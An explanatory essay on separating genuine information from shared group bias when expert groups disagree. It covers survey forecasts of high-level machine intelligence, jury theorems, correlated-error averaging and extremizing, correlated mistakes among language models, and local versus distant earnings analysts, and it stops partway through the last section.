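# Telling information from group bias when experts disagree along group lines

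## When experts disagree along group lines

Experts who forecast the same event often divide by the region where they trained, or by employer, field or gender. The difference between two groups' typical forecasts on the same question is a *group gap*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a large one from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The survey went to everyone who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 researchers replied. One question was about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

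A government or company that plans around HLMI usually wants one date, so someone has to combine the forecasts, which is called *pooling*. Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' probabilities for each year and arrived at 45 years. Averaging is sensible if the groups know about equally much and make unrelated mistakes. It is a poor choice if the researchers trained in Asia noticed something the others missed, because their forecast then deserves more weight, or if those researchers shared a mistake, because their forecast then deserves less. The group forecasts of 30 and 74 years are consistent with both possibilities.

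### Information, group bias and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin example to explain why forecasts can differ. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the results should say 0.25.

Now suppose the forecaster learns how the first toss came out. The right forecast is 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. The forecasts now vary with the outcome because the forecaster has *information*, meaning evidence or understanding that moves a forecast toward the truth. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time has a bias, an error in one direction. Without news of the tosses, this person forecasts 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) when the right forecast is 0.25. When the members of a group share such an error, it is *group bias*. A forecaster who hears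 the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also switches between 0 and 0.5, but these forecasts don't vary with the outcome. This is *noise*, scatter in individual forecasts that is unrelated to the truth or the group.

Noise does little to open a gap between large groups because it pushes some members' estimates up and others down. Information and group bias each push a whole group's estimates in the same direction, and they can look identical from outside. Suppose three groups estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads, and the first toss comes up heads. A group that has heard this says 0.5, and a group that has not says 0.25. The third group has heard nothing either, but its members believe the coin lands heads 71% of the time, so they also say 0.5, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The first and third groups are equally far above the second,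 but only the first has any information about the toss.

Over many rounds the two groups can be told apart, because the informed group drops to 0 after every tail while the biased group keeps repeating 0.5. A single round isn't enough to do this. Satopää and colleagues make a similar point about bias and noise. They think it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate the two for one event, but feasible with forecasts of many events. The arrival of HLMI is a single event, so forecasts of it present the same difficulty.

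### Four explanations of a gap

The groups may have *different evidence*, because researchers read different papers, talk to different colleagues and work on different systems. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the people least concerned about catastrophic risk from AI were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research. A third of the sample had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) or knew only its name. But the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the concepts of ordinary machine learning, so each side had some knowledge that the other lacked.

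*Shared bias* is different, though it can have the same origin. People who had the same teachers, or who all rely on one misleading report, will tend to err in the same direction, even if none of them is careless or dishonest. Each may reason well from an assumption that nobody in the group questions, and agreement among colleagues then feels like confirmation.

Sometimes the groups *interpret the question differently*. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, studied how members of the public in Britain and China interpret the probability phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The panel assigns a numerical range to each phrase, such as "unlikely". British readers departed somewhat from the official numbers, while Chinese readers departed from them much more and also varied more among themselves.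 A forecast that used these phrases would show a gap between the two countries even if everyone held the same belief about the climate. The HLMI survey avoided this problem by collecting numbers, but respondents could still interpret "every task" differently. One may think of paid work and another of everything people do, including raising children.

The remaining explanation is *selection*, in which people join a group, or stay in it, because of what they already believe. Philosophy of religion is a clear case. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites an earlier survey in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. When De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field, 43.9% named a religious upbringing, a religious identity or experience, or both. Many of them evidently held their religious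 beliefs before they chose their specialty.

Selection can bring together people with accurate beliefs as easily as people with mistaken ones, so it should not be treated as a kind of bias or as sufficient reason to discount a group's views. For example, 20 of 100 AI researchers might come across an unpublished result that really does point to early HLMI, shorten their forecasts, and take jobs at the laboratory that produced it. A survey would then find that the laboratory's staff expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, and the staff would be right to. Now suppose that the result was a blunder but the same 20 people believed it. They would take the same jobs and give the same forecasts, but the difference between their forecasts and those of other researchers would be due to an error.

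Selection also affects who ends up in a survey. Field wrote to 1,090 people and about one in ten answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship program in Cambridge. A survey like this may reflect the opinion of one network within a profession rather than the profession as a whole.

These explanations can apply to the same person. A researcher may enter a field because of an early conviction, learn real evidence there, and also pick up the field's blind spots.

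### Why the gap alone cannot decide

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the right answer to the HLMI question is a single number of years, T. If T is 30, the respondents trained in North America are 44 years off and those trained in Asia are exactly right. If T is 74, it is the other way round. If T is 52, both groups are 22 years off, one too early and the other too late. T can also lie outside the range: at 20, both groups are too late, by 10 and by 54 years. Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives the same result every time:

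(74 − T) − (30 − T) = 44

T drops out. The gap fixes the difference between the two errors and leaves the size of each one open.

More respondents do not change this. The figures of 30 and 74 years come from 68 and 64 people, few enough for chance to matter. Sampling uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of respondents, so a hundred times as many would cut it to a tenth. Analysts would then know the gap between the two groups very precisely, but T would still drop out. The survey has grown, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round. But a larger sample of a group mostly adds people with the same evidence and the same blind spots. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, covers a closely related case, in which errors arise because forecasters share information and the resulting bias does not shrink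 as the crowd grows.

Opinion polls have the same problem. Each polling company has its own way of reaching voters and phrasing questions, which pushes its results in a fairly constant direction. Pollsters call this bias a "house effect". Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, gives an example in which one company polls 1,400 people and puts the Coalition, one of the two main sides in Australian politics, at 53%, while another polls 2,500 and puts it at 50%. Pooling the polls, with more weight on the larger one, gives 51.1% and reduces the margin of error to 1.5 points, from 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls. But if both companies lean the same way, pooling only makes people more confident in a biased figure.

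Correcting for house effects requires knowing how large they are, and as Jackman points out, anyone who knew each poll's bias would already know the true level of support. In a version of the paper written before the 2004 Australian election, Jackman got around this by assuming that the polls were right on average, but he dropped the assumption after the election because the data did not support it. The 66 polls of that campaign contained over 72,000 interviews, yet the election result was still needed to show which companies had been off. Similarly, the midpoint between 30 and 74 years, 52, is correct only if the two groups err by equal amounts in opposite directions.

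Examining the individual forecasts more closely does not help much either. Each forecast combines what its author alone knows with what everyone knows, and someone who sees only the final number cannot separate the two. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) concludes that when forecasts are pooled, any weight given to a forecast applies to both parts.

### Five checks

Telling information from group bias therefore takes evidence from outside the forecasts. Five checks supply it: accuracy, movers, exchange, interest and wording.

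*Accuracy* is the most direct check. It compares each group's forecasts with what happened, and it is the only check that measures error itself. It needs many outcomes, since one success may be luck, and the more accurate group can differ by subject. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, domain experts competed with superforecasters, people picked for their unusually accurate records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters were closer on the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity (they forecast $4.50 a kilogram and the experts $3.50, against an actual $7.50), and the experts were closer on AI progress. Accuracy is harder to use as a check on distant forecasts. Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation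 with their views on long-run risk, so a good short-run record did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

People who change groups provide another kind of evidence. If these movers revise their forecasts after they arrive, the new group is influencing them. If they keep their old forecasts, the gap between the groups probably predates membership. Of the 139 philosophers of religion whom De Cruz surveyed, 17 had gone from belief to nonbelief or agnosticism and 13 had gone the other way. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field turns its members into theists, and they fit the idea that theists choose the field. But the survey relied on memory and missed anyone who had lost interest and left the field. Movers also choose when to move, so a change of mind may have caused the move. Forecasts from before and after the move would help show which came first. Even then,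 a newcomer who adopts the group's view may have learned something or may have picked up its bias.

With *exchange*, the two groups show each other their evidence and then forecast again. If the gap came from different evidence, it should narrow, and a group that moves toward the other after seeing its evidence was probably missing something. If the gap survives a serious exchange, missing evidence becomes a less likely explanation, and shared bias or different starting assumptions become more likely. Agreement proves less than it seems to, though, because people also defer to confidence and to majorities. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants updated their estimates in groups. Members of groups that began with a common bias gave more weight to their peers' signals and then made larger errors. Two groups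 could close their gap this way and both end up further from the truth.

Another check, *interest*, is whether each group's view favors what it stands to gain. Field had respondents rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. Each answer suits its group's livelihood, since worry about AI brings funding to safety research and confidence in AI sells products. The check therefore gives equal reason to suspect both groups and cannot show which is right. A belief can be both profitable and true, and the job that creates the interest often provides relevant knowledge too. A group with less at stake is more informative. Academics, who mostly have no product to sell, averaged 3.27, much closer to industry than to the safety researchers, which suggests that commercial interest does not fully explain the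 gap. A forecast that runs against its author's interest also deserves some extra weight.

The *wording* check is the easiest, because it needs only a second version of the question. If the gap shrinks when the question changes form but keeps its meaning, part of the gap came from how people read the question. Grace and colleagues got different forecasts when they asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability than when they asked for its probability by a given year, although the two forms are logically equivalent. The check compares the size of the gap under each wording, since a new phrasing can shift both groups equally and leave the gap unchanged. Rewording may also fail to fix the problem. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) found that writing more concrete questions had worked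 unevenly, and proposed measuring directly how differently respondents use the answer categories. A gap that remains after all these checks is probably a real disagreement about the world, and either group may still be wrong.

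## Averaging forecasts that share errors or information

At a livestock show in Plymouth, England, visitors paid sixpence to guess how much a fat ox would weigh once butchered and dressed, with prizes for the best guesses. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) analyzed the 787 usable cards. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the actual weight of 1,198 pounds. Single guesses were much less reliable, and about half were more than 37 pounds from the median.

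Some of the competitors were butchers and farmers, while others had little basis for their guesses. Galton thought it mattered that their judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". In an average, a guess that is 40 pounds too high offsets one that is 40 pounds too low. If a persuasive speaker had told the crowd that the ox was mostly fat, the guesses would have erred in the same direction and fewer of the errors would have cancelled.

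The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, had proved a similar result for votes in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, and each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. If the voters are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. With three such voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With 101 who are each right 60% of the time, it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the number of voters grows.

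Independence is a strong condition. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that jurors all observe the same body of evidence rather than the crime itself, and that this evidence can mislead them all. If the evidence points clearly to the wrong verdict in one trial out of ten, a jury that reads it perfectly will be wrong that often, whether it has twelve members or a thousand. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry by Dietrich and Spiekermann, accordingly describes Condorcet's conclusions as controversial.

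*Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority of correlated voters still converges on the truth, only more slowly, as long as the circumstances they share never push their chance of being right below one half. If those circumstances sometimes do, some risk of error remains however many voters there are.

### How a shared error survives averaging

The same problem affects forecasts of a number, such as the years until HLMI, and there the damage is easy to calculate. Write each forecast as

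forecast = truth + group error + individual error

Everyone in a group has the same group error, which may come from a group bias or from evidence the whole group lacks. The individual error differs from person to person. Suppose both errors average to zero over many groups and people and are unrelated to each other. The variance (average squared size) is τ² for the group error and σ² for the individual error.

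Now average the forecasts of n people in one group. The group error is part of every forecast, so it passes into the average at full size. The individual errors are unrelated, so their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The error variance of the average is therefore τ² + σ²/n, and only the second part shrinks as people join. With G groups of n people, and group errors that are unrelated to one another, the group errors partly cancel too:

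error variance of the average = τ²/G + σ²/(Gn)

If the group error is typically 10 years (τ = 10) and the individual error is typically 20 years (σ = 20), a single forecaster has an error variance of 100 + 400 = 500, which gives a typical error of 22.4 years. Averaging 100 people from one group reduces the variance to 100 + 4 and the typical error to about 10.2 years. Averaging 25 people from each of four groups reduces the variance to 25 + 4 and the typical error to about 5.4 years.

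An analyst who surveyed only one group would have no warning of this. The forecasts would scatter by about 20 years. Using the usual formula, the analyst would divide 20 by the square root of 100 and report an uncertainty of 2 years, when the true uncertainty was about 10.

It is convenient to express the problem as a correlation. Within a group, the correlation between two members' errors is the share of the error variance that comes from the group:

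ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 100/500 = 0.2

The *effective number of forecasters* is the number of independent people, each as error-prone as a single member of the group, whose average would be as reliable as the group's. Setting (τ² + σ²)/k equal to τ² + σ²/n and solving for k gives

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the 100 people, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. As n grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of limit and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A follow-up article is titled *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991).

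With the same values of τ and σ, other arrangements compare as follows.

| Who forecasts | Typical error of the average (years) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 22.4 | 1 |
| One group of 10 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| One group of 100 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| One group of 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Four groups of 2 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Four groups of 25 | 5.4 | 17.2 |
| 100 groups of 1 | 2.2 | 100 |

Eight people from four groups do better than a thousand people from one, even at a fairly mild correlation of 0.2. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) works through a panel of twelve evaluators with similar training whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts the noise to 0.29 of one member's but hardly reduces the bias, removing only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

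The formula also applies to surveys with groups of unequal size. Suppose 90 respondents come from one group and 10 from a second. Averaging all 100 forecasts gives a typical error of 9.3 years, because the result mostly reproduces the first group's error. Averaging each group separately and then averaging the two results gives 7.8 years, even though the second group's average is noisier.

The size of a group gap gives a rough idea of how large the group errors are. If two large groups have unrelated errors, the midpoint between their forecasts is typically off by half the typical gap. For the HLMI forecasts of 30 and 74 years, this suggests an error of around 22 years, however many people respond. This estimate is crude because it treats a single observed gap as typical. It is also too low if the two groups share an error, because a shared error doesn't change the gap.

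### Why a biased crowd still beats a random member

Averaging the judgments of people who share an error is still better than asking one of them. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member drawn at random. The draw can favor more skilled members.

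Their condition compares two sums. If the quantity is a fixed number, the crowd's sum is the squared bias of its average plus the variance of that average. The individual's sum is a single member's squared bias plus variance, averaged over the members who might be drawn. When all members have the same bias, it cancels, leaving only the variances to compare. The variance of the crowd's average is smaller than the members' average variance unless their errors always rise and fall together by the same amount.

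A crowd can pass this test and still be badly wrong. Suppose 100 forecasters all tend to overshoot by 50 years, with individual errors scattered by 20 years around that. A random member has a typical error of 53.9 years and the average has one of 50.0, so the crowd counts as wise. Davis-Stober and colleagues found something like this when they reanalyzed an earlier experiment on sports betting, in which the experimenters had increased the participants' bias by manipulating the information they saw. The crowd's predictions weren't particularly accurate, but they still beat the individuals' in every condition. The result is a reason to average a group's forecasts rather than pick one member's, but it doesn't help a planner decide how far to trust the group.

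Davis-Stober and colleagues show that a crowd improves most on its members when their errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high when another is too low. If two forecasters each have a typical error of 20 years, their average has a typical error of 17.3 years when their errors correlate at 0.5, 14.1 when the errors are independent, and 10 when they correlate at −0.5. Adding a less skilled outsider can therefore improve the average more than adding another insider. Pairing one of these forecasters with an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate at 0.9 lowers the typical error only from 20 to 19.5 years, while pairing them with an independent outsider whose typical error is 25 years lowers it to 16.

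### When separate evidence calls for more than an average

Shared errors can make us too confident in an average, but pooling can also produce too little confidence when the groups hold different pieces of evidence.

Suppose two groups both start at 50% on some event, which is odds of 1 to 1 (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Each group then sees evidence that triples the odds to 3 to 1, so each forecasts 75%. If both read the same report, the combined forecast should be 75%, because the second group's forecast repeats the first. If they read separate reports whose errors are unrelated, the odds triple twice, to 9 to 1, and the combined forecast should be 90%.

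Both forecasts are 75% in each case, so any mean or median of them is also 75%. That is correct for the groups that read the same report and 15 points too low for the others.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives a medical example. One doctor sees only a patient's MRI and another sees only the blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor, but any average of their forecasts is still 90%. The underestimate grows with the number of forecasters. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) considers a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one toss land heads should put the chance of heads at 67%. If two experts each see a different toss land heads, their combined information justifies 75%. By the same calculation, ten such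 experts would each say 67% when their ten tosses together justify 92%.

Forecasters can correct for this by *extremizing*, which means moving the average further from 50%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues did this with forecasts by more than 1,300 experts in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). Their method in effect averages the forecasts on the log odds scale and multiplies the result by a constant, which is its only adjustable parameter. If two forecasts of 75% rest on the same evidence, a constant of 1 is appropriate and leaves the average at 75%. If they rest on separate evidence, a constant of 2 is appropriate and turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, or 90%. When two groups' evidence partly overlaps, the constant should be between 1 and 2.

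Another reason to extremize has nothing to do with evidence. The probability scale is compressed at its ends, so random error pulls an average toward 50% (*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, 2014). Suppose the right answer is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster overstates the odds by a factor of four and says 98.7%, while another understates them by the same factor and says 82.6%. Their errors are equal and opposite in log odds, but the average of the two probabilities is only 90.7%. Taking the median or averaging log odds avoids this distortion.

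Extremizing makes the forecast less accurate when the groups share their evidence. In the example above, moving from 75% to 90% when both groups have read the same report is an error of the same size as staying at 75% when they have read separate reports.

Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Evidence moved the forecasters up from 20%, so the pooled forecast should be above 30%, but a simple rule would push it toward zero because 30% is below 50%. If two forecasters reached 30% from separate evidence, the pooled forecast should be about 42%, whereas doubling the log odds would give about 16%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore measures extremeness from the forecast people would make before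 seeing any particular evidence. For an event like HLMI, experts may not agree on that starting forecast.

How much extremizing helps in practice is less clear than tournament results suggest. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that when forecasters hold different amounts of information, moving a pooled forecast slightly toward 0 or 1 is more likely to improve it than to worsen it, though improvement isn't guaranteed on any one question. But some of the measured gains may come from how tournaments score forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives an example in which honest probabilities score 0.193 under a flawed tournament rule and extremized ones score 0.182, where lower is better. Under a corrected rule, the honest probabilities score 0.154 and the extremized ones 0.160.

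The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the groups' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. Forecasters usually set the amount using past questions. Results from those questions can also be used to weight forecasters by their past performance. When there are no past results, some methods use each forecaster's predictions of the others' answers instead (*peer prediction*).

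### The Bias-Information-Noise model

*Bias, Information, Noise*, by Satopää and colleagues, presents a statistical model that can estimate how much of a group's inaccuracy comes from each source, given enough past questions.

The model starts from an imaginary total of all the evidence that bears on a question, past and future. Evidence for the event counts as positive and evidence against it as negative, and the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster sees part of this evidence, mixes in some irrelevant material, forms a private total, and converts it into a probability. Over many questions the model compares the private totals with the true ones, and it describes each group of forecasters with three numbers:

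- Bias is the difference between the average private total and the average true total.
- Information is the covariance between the private total and the true total, meaning how far they move together. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything.
- Noise is whatever variance in the private total remains after subtracting the information.

A version of the coin game from the previous section illustrates the subtraction, using probabilities in place of totals. A forecaster must give the chance that two tosses both land heads. The researcher reports the results of two tosses, but only one of them belongs to the game. The forecaster, who doesn't know this, says 100% after hearing of two heads and 0% otherwise. Over many rounds, these forecasts have a variance of 0.1875. Their covariance with the outcome is 0.0625, the same as for a forecaster who honestly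 reported on the one relevant toss. So 0.0625 of the variance is information and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

Nobody can see the totals, so the model infers the three numbers from the probabilities that forecasters reported and from what then happened. Bias means forecasting events more or less often than they occur, and information is covariance with the outcome, so neither can be measured without outcomes. The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about these faults, they would correct for them, and their forecasts would then look the same as those of unbiased people with less information.

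In simulations with 10 to 200 questions, the estimates got closer to the true values as the number of questions grew. The real comparisons used 87 to 191 questions each, from forecasting tournaments on world events that a U.S. intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, had entered thousands of volunteers and tested three ways of making them more accurate. Some took a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning, some worked in teams, and the most accurate 2% each year became superforecasters, who worked together the next year. The analysis used forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not).

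Superforecasters had an error score of 0.08 and untrained individuals 0.19. According to the model, lower noise reduced error by 23.5% of the untrained forecasters' score, lower bias by 15.0%, and more information by 8.1%. The tutorial helped almost entirely by reducing noise, though it was meant to correct biases such as ignoring how often events of a given kind happen. Teamwork was the only method that clearly reduced bias, perhaps because the researchers had warned teams about groupthink and told them to argue with one another. Most groups shared the bias of expecting change too often, when only about 19% of questions ended in a change from the status quo. According to the model, removing all noise would roughly halve the error score. Removing all bias would cut it by roughly a quarter, as would supplying all the missing information.

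These results explain much of the success of averaging. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the same model to pooling methods and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, also reduced bias and made better use of scattered information. Averaging therefore reduces the largest source of error in these tournaments. This is less reassuring when large groups disagree, because little of the gap between them comes from noise.

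The model's categories also differ from the ones needed here, because it defines bias as a tendency that persists across questions, such as always expecting too much change. A group that leans too high on one question and too low on the next would show little bias, and its errors would count as noise. But averaging the members' forecasts would not remove these errors, because the whole group makes them together. The model does allow for correlation between forecasters on a single event, which Satopää and colleagues note can come from shared information or shared misconceptions.

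### How far language models err together

Correlated errors among human experts are hard to measure because the same experts rarely answer hundreds of questions with known answers. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, routinely do. They can also be grouped by developer, much as experts can be grouped by university or employer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed in 60% of these cases on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The random baseline probably exaggerates the contrast, because some wrong options are more tempting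 than others, to people as well as models. But pairs of models facing the same tempting options can still differ in how often they agree, so we can ask what the pairs that agree more often have in common.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often. With other characteristics held constant, a shared developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points in the larger comparison and by 2.2 in the smaller one. In a third test, in which 20 models rated job applicants' résumés, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In the smaller comparison, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did, even if different companies had made them.

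Work from 2026 has found even less of a developer effect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, and at only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker, openly available one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family did not make different mistakes, contrary to the experimenters' expectation. Its errors were more similar to those of the other family's large model than the errors of that family's large and small models were to each other.

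*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the effective-number formula to small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, which makes 30 models equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more alike among models from the same family than among the rest. A language model's developer is therefore a poor guide to which other models share its errors, and a survey that balanced its respondents by employer could be wrong to assume that employer shows which people share errors.

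The correlations are also high for forecasts of real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. By the formula above, three forecasters at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three at 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two forecasters both give 60% to an event and it fails to happen, both have missed by 60 points, even if 60% was the best possible forecast. The gap between models and people is hard to interpret unless both figures include this shared chance error or both exclude it.

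*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a shared error that was clearly one of interpretation. Three models had to decide whether the first U.S. budget reconciliation bill to become law cut Medicaid by at least $800 billion. All three worked out that the documents they read implied cuts of about $825 billion, but they answered "no" because no document said outright that the bill had become law. The correct answer was "yes", and a majority vote could not fix the error because all three models made it.

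Such joint failures are more common than you would expect from an average correlation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all of them failed on the same 16, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model fitted to their average pairwise correlation of 0.46 predicted 0.11%, less than one question. The mismatch persisted even with only one model from each company. An effective number computed from the average correlation can therefore be too high for the hardest questions, where all the forecasters may be wrong together.

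A crowd can still be accurate when its forecasts are highly correlated. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier tournament in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people on 31 questions. Correlation limits how much each additional forecaster helps, but a crowd that starts out accurate can do well without adding many.

### A shared starting error in human groups

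A shared error can also grow once people start talking, as *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* found in a group experiment. In groups of four, 600 participants estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds. They could see a thermometer that was always right, but the researchers had told them it might be wrong. Temperatures ran from 50 to 250 on a scale without units, so many readings looked too hot for a room. In the first round, before anyone had seen another person's estimate, participants guessed about 14 to 18 degrees too low on average.

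The researchers then tested whether a person's own first-round error or the group's average first-round error better predicted that person's later errors. The group's average error was usually smaller, because some individual errors cancelled, but it was the stronger predictor, with a regression coefficient of 0.592 against 0.162 for the person's own error. This comparison slightly favors the group, because its average includes the person's own first guess. The other three members' errors alone predicted the person's later errors about as well as the person's own error did.

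The experiment also varied whether errors were shared while the groups were communicating. In one condition, the computer altered each estimate by up to 5 degrees and showed the same altered number to all its viewers. In another, it altered the estimate separately for each viewer. The alterations were the same size in both conditions, but groups in the first spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value. In that condition, 7.5% of participants ended up close to their peers and far from the truth on average, compared with 2.9% in the second. The figure was 4.1% in groups that saw unaltered estimates.

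## Local and foreign analysts forecasting company earnings

Analysts at brokerage firms publish predictions of the profit per share that companies will report for a coming quarter or year. These *earnings forecasts* are useful for studying group gaps because there are a great many of them and the company soon publishes the actual figure. Bernile, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Has Local Informational Advantage Disappeared?*, analyzed about 812,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings at US companies from 1996 to 2008. Researchers can often find out where each analyst works, so they can compare analysts near a company with those far away. Since all the analysts are predicting the same published number, the case passes the wording check almost automatically.

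### How large the local advantage is

In *Do local analysts know more?*, Bae, Stulz and Tan (2008) compared analysts who live in a company's home country with analysts who live elsewhere. Across 32 countries, the local analysts' forecasts were more precise, even after allowing for the characteristics of the companies and the analysts.

Local analysts' advantage was larger in countries where companies disclosed less, where managers did more to smooth earnings, and where share prices mostly reflected news about the whole market rather than individual companies. Smoothing means using discretion over accounting to report steadier profits than the business produced. The reported figure then depends partly on what managers choose to show, and someone who knows their habits has a better chance of guessing it. Public sources reveal less in all these places, so local knowledge should help more. If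 local analysts were simply more talented, there would be no obvious reason for their lead to follow this pattern.

Distance also matters within a single country. In *The Geography of Equity Analysis*, Malloy (2005) found that US analysts based near a company forecast its earnings more accurately than other analysts did. The effect was strongest for companies in small cities and remote areas. Share prices also moved more when a nearby analyst revised a forecast, so investors evidently considered those revisions more informative.

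Some companies' earnings are much harder to predict than others', so comparing raw errors would penalize analysts who cover them. Malloy therefore compared each analyst's error with the average error of everyone who forecast the same earnings report. If three analysts are off by 2, 4 and 6 cents a share, the average error is 4 cents and their scores are −2, 0 and +2.

Local analysts had a small advantage in the US. Bernile and colleagues counted an analyst as local if the company's headquarters was in the same state. From 1996 to 1999, a local forecast was about 0.9 percentage points more likely than a distant one to beat the median forecast. Hundreds of thousands of forecasts are enough to detect this difference, but an investor with one forecast of each kind would barely notice it.

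### Skill, choice of companies and access to management

Better analysts might happen to work near more companies. To rule this out, Bernile and colleagues compared each analyst's forecasts for nearby companies with the same analyst's forecasts for distant ones in the same quarter, which holds general talent, experience and employer constant.

Analysts' choice of companies is harder to rule out as an explanation for the local advantage. Nearby companies' share of the average analyst's list was 9.6 percentage points higher than their share of all the companies available. Some analysts may have picked local companies they already understood, in which case part of the measured advantage comes from that choice. An investor deciding how far to trust the published forecasts can ignore this, because the forecasts are just as accurate either way. It would matter to a brokerage that moved an analyst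 to another city and expected the forecasts to improve.

Local analysts may also have known the executives. Until the late 1990s, US companies typically limited their earnings calls and conversations with top managers to analysts and large investors, and being nearby may have made access easier. In October 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, began requiring companies to release important information to all investors at the same time, under a rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting. Meanwhile, the share of Americans using the internet rose from 36% at the end of 1999 to 62% in 2003.

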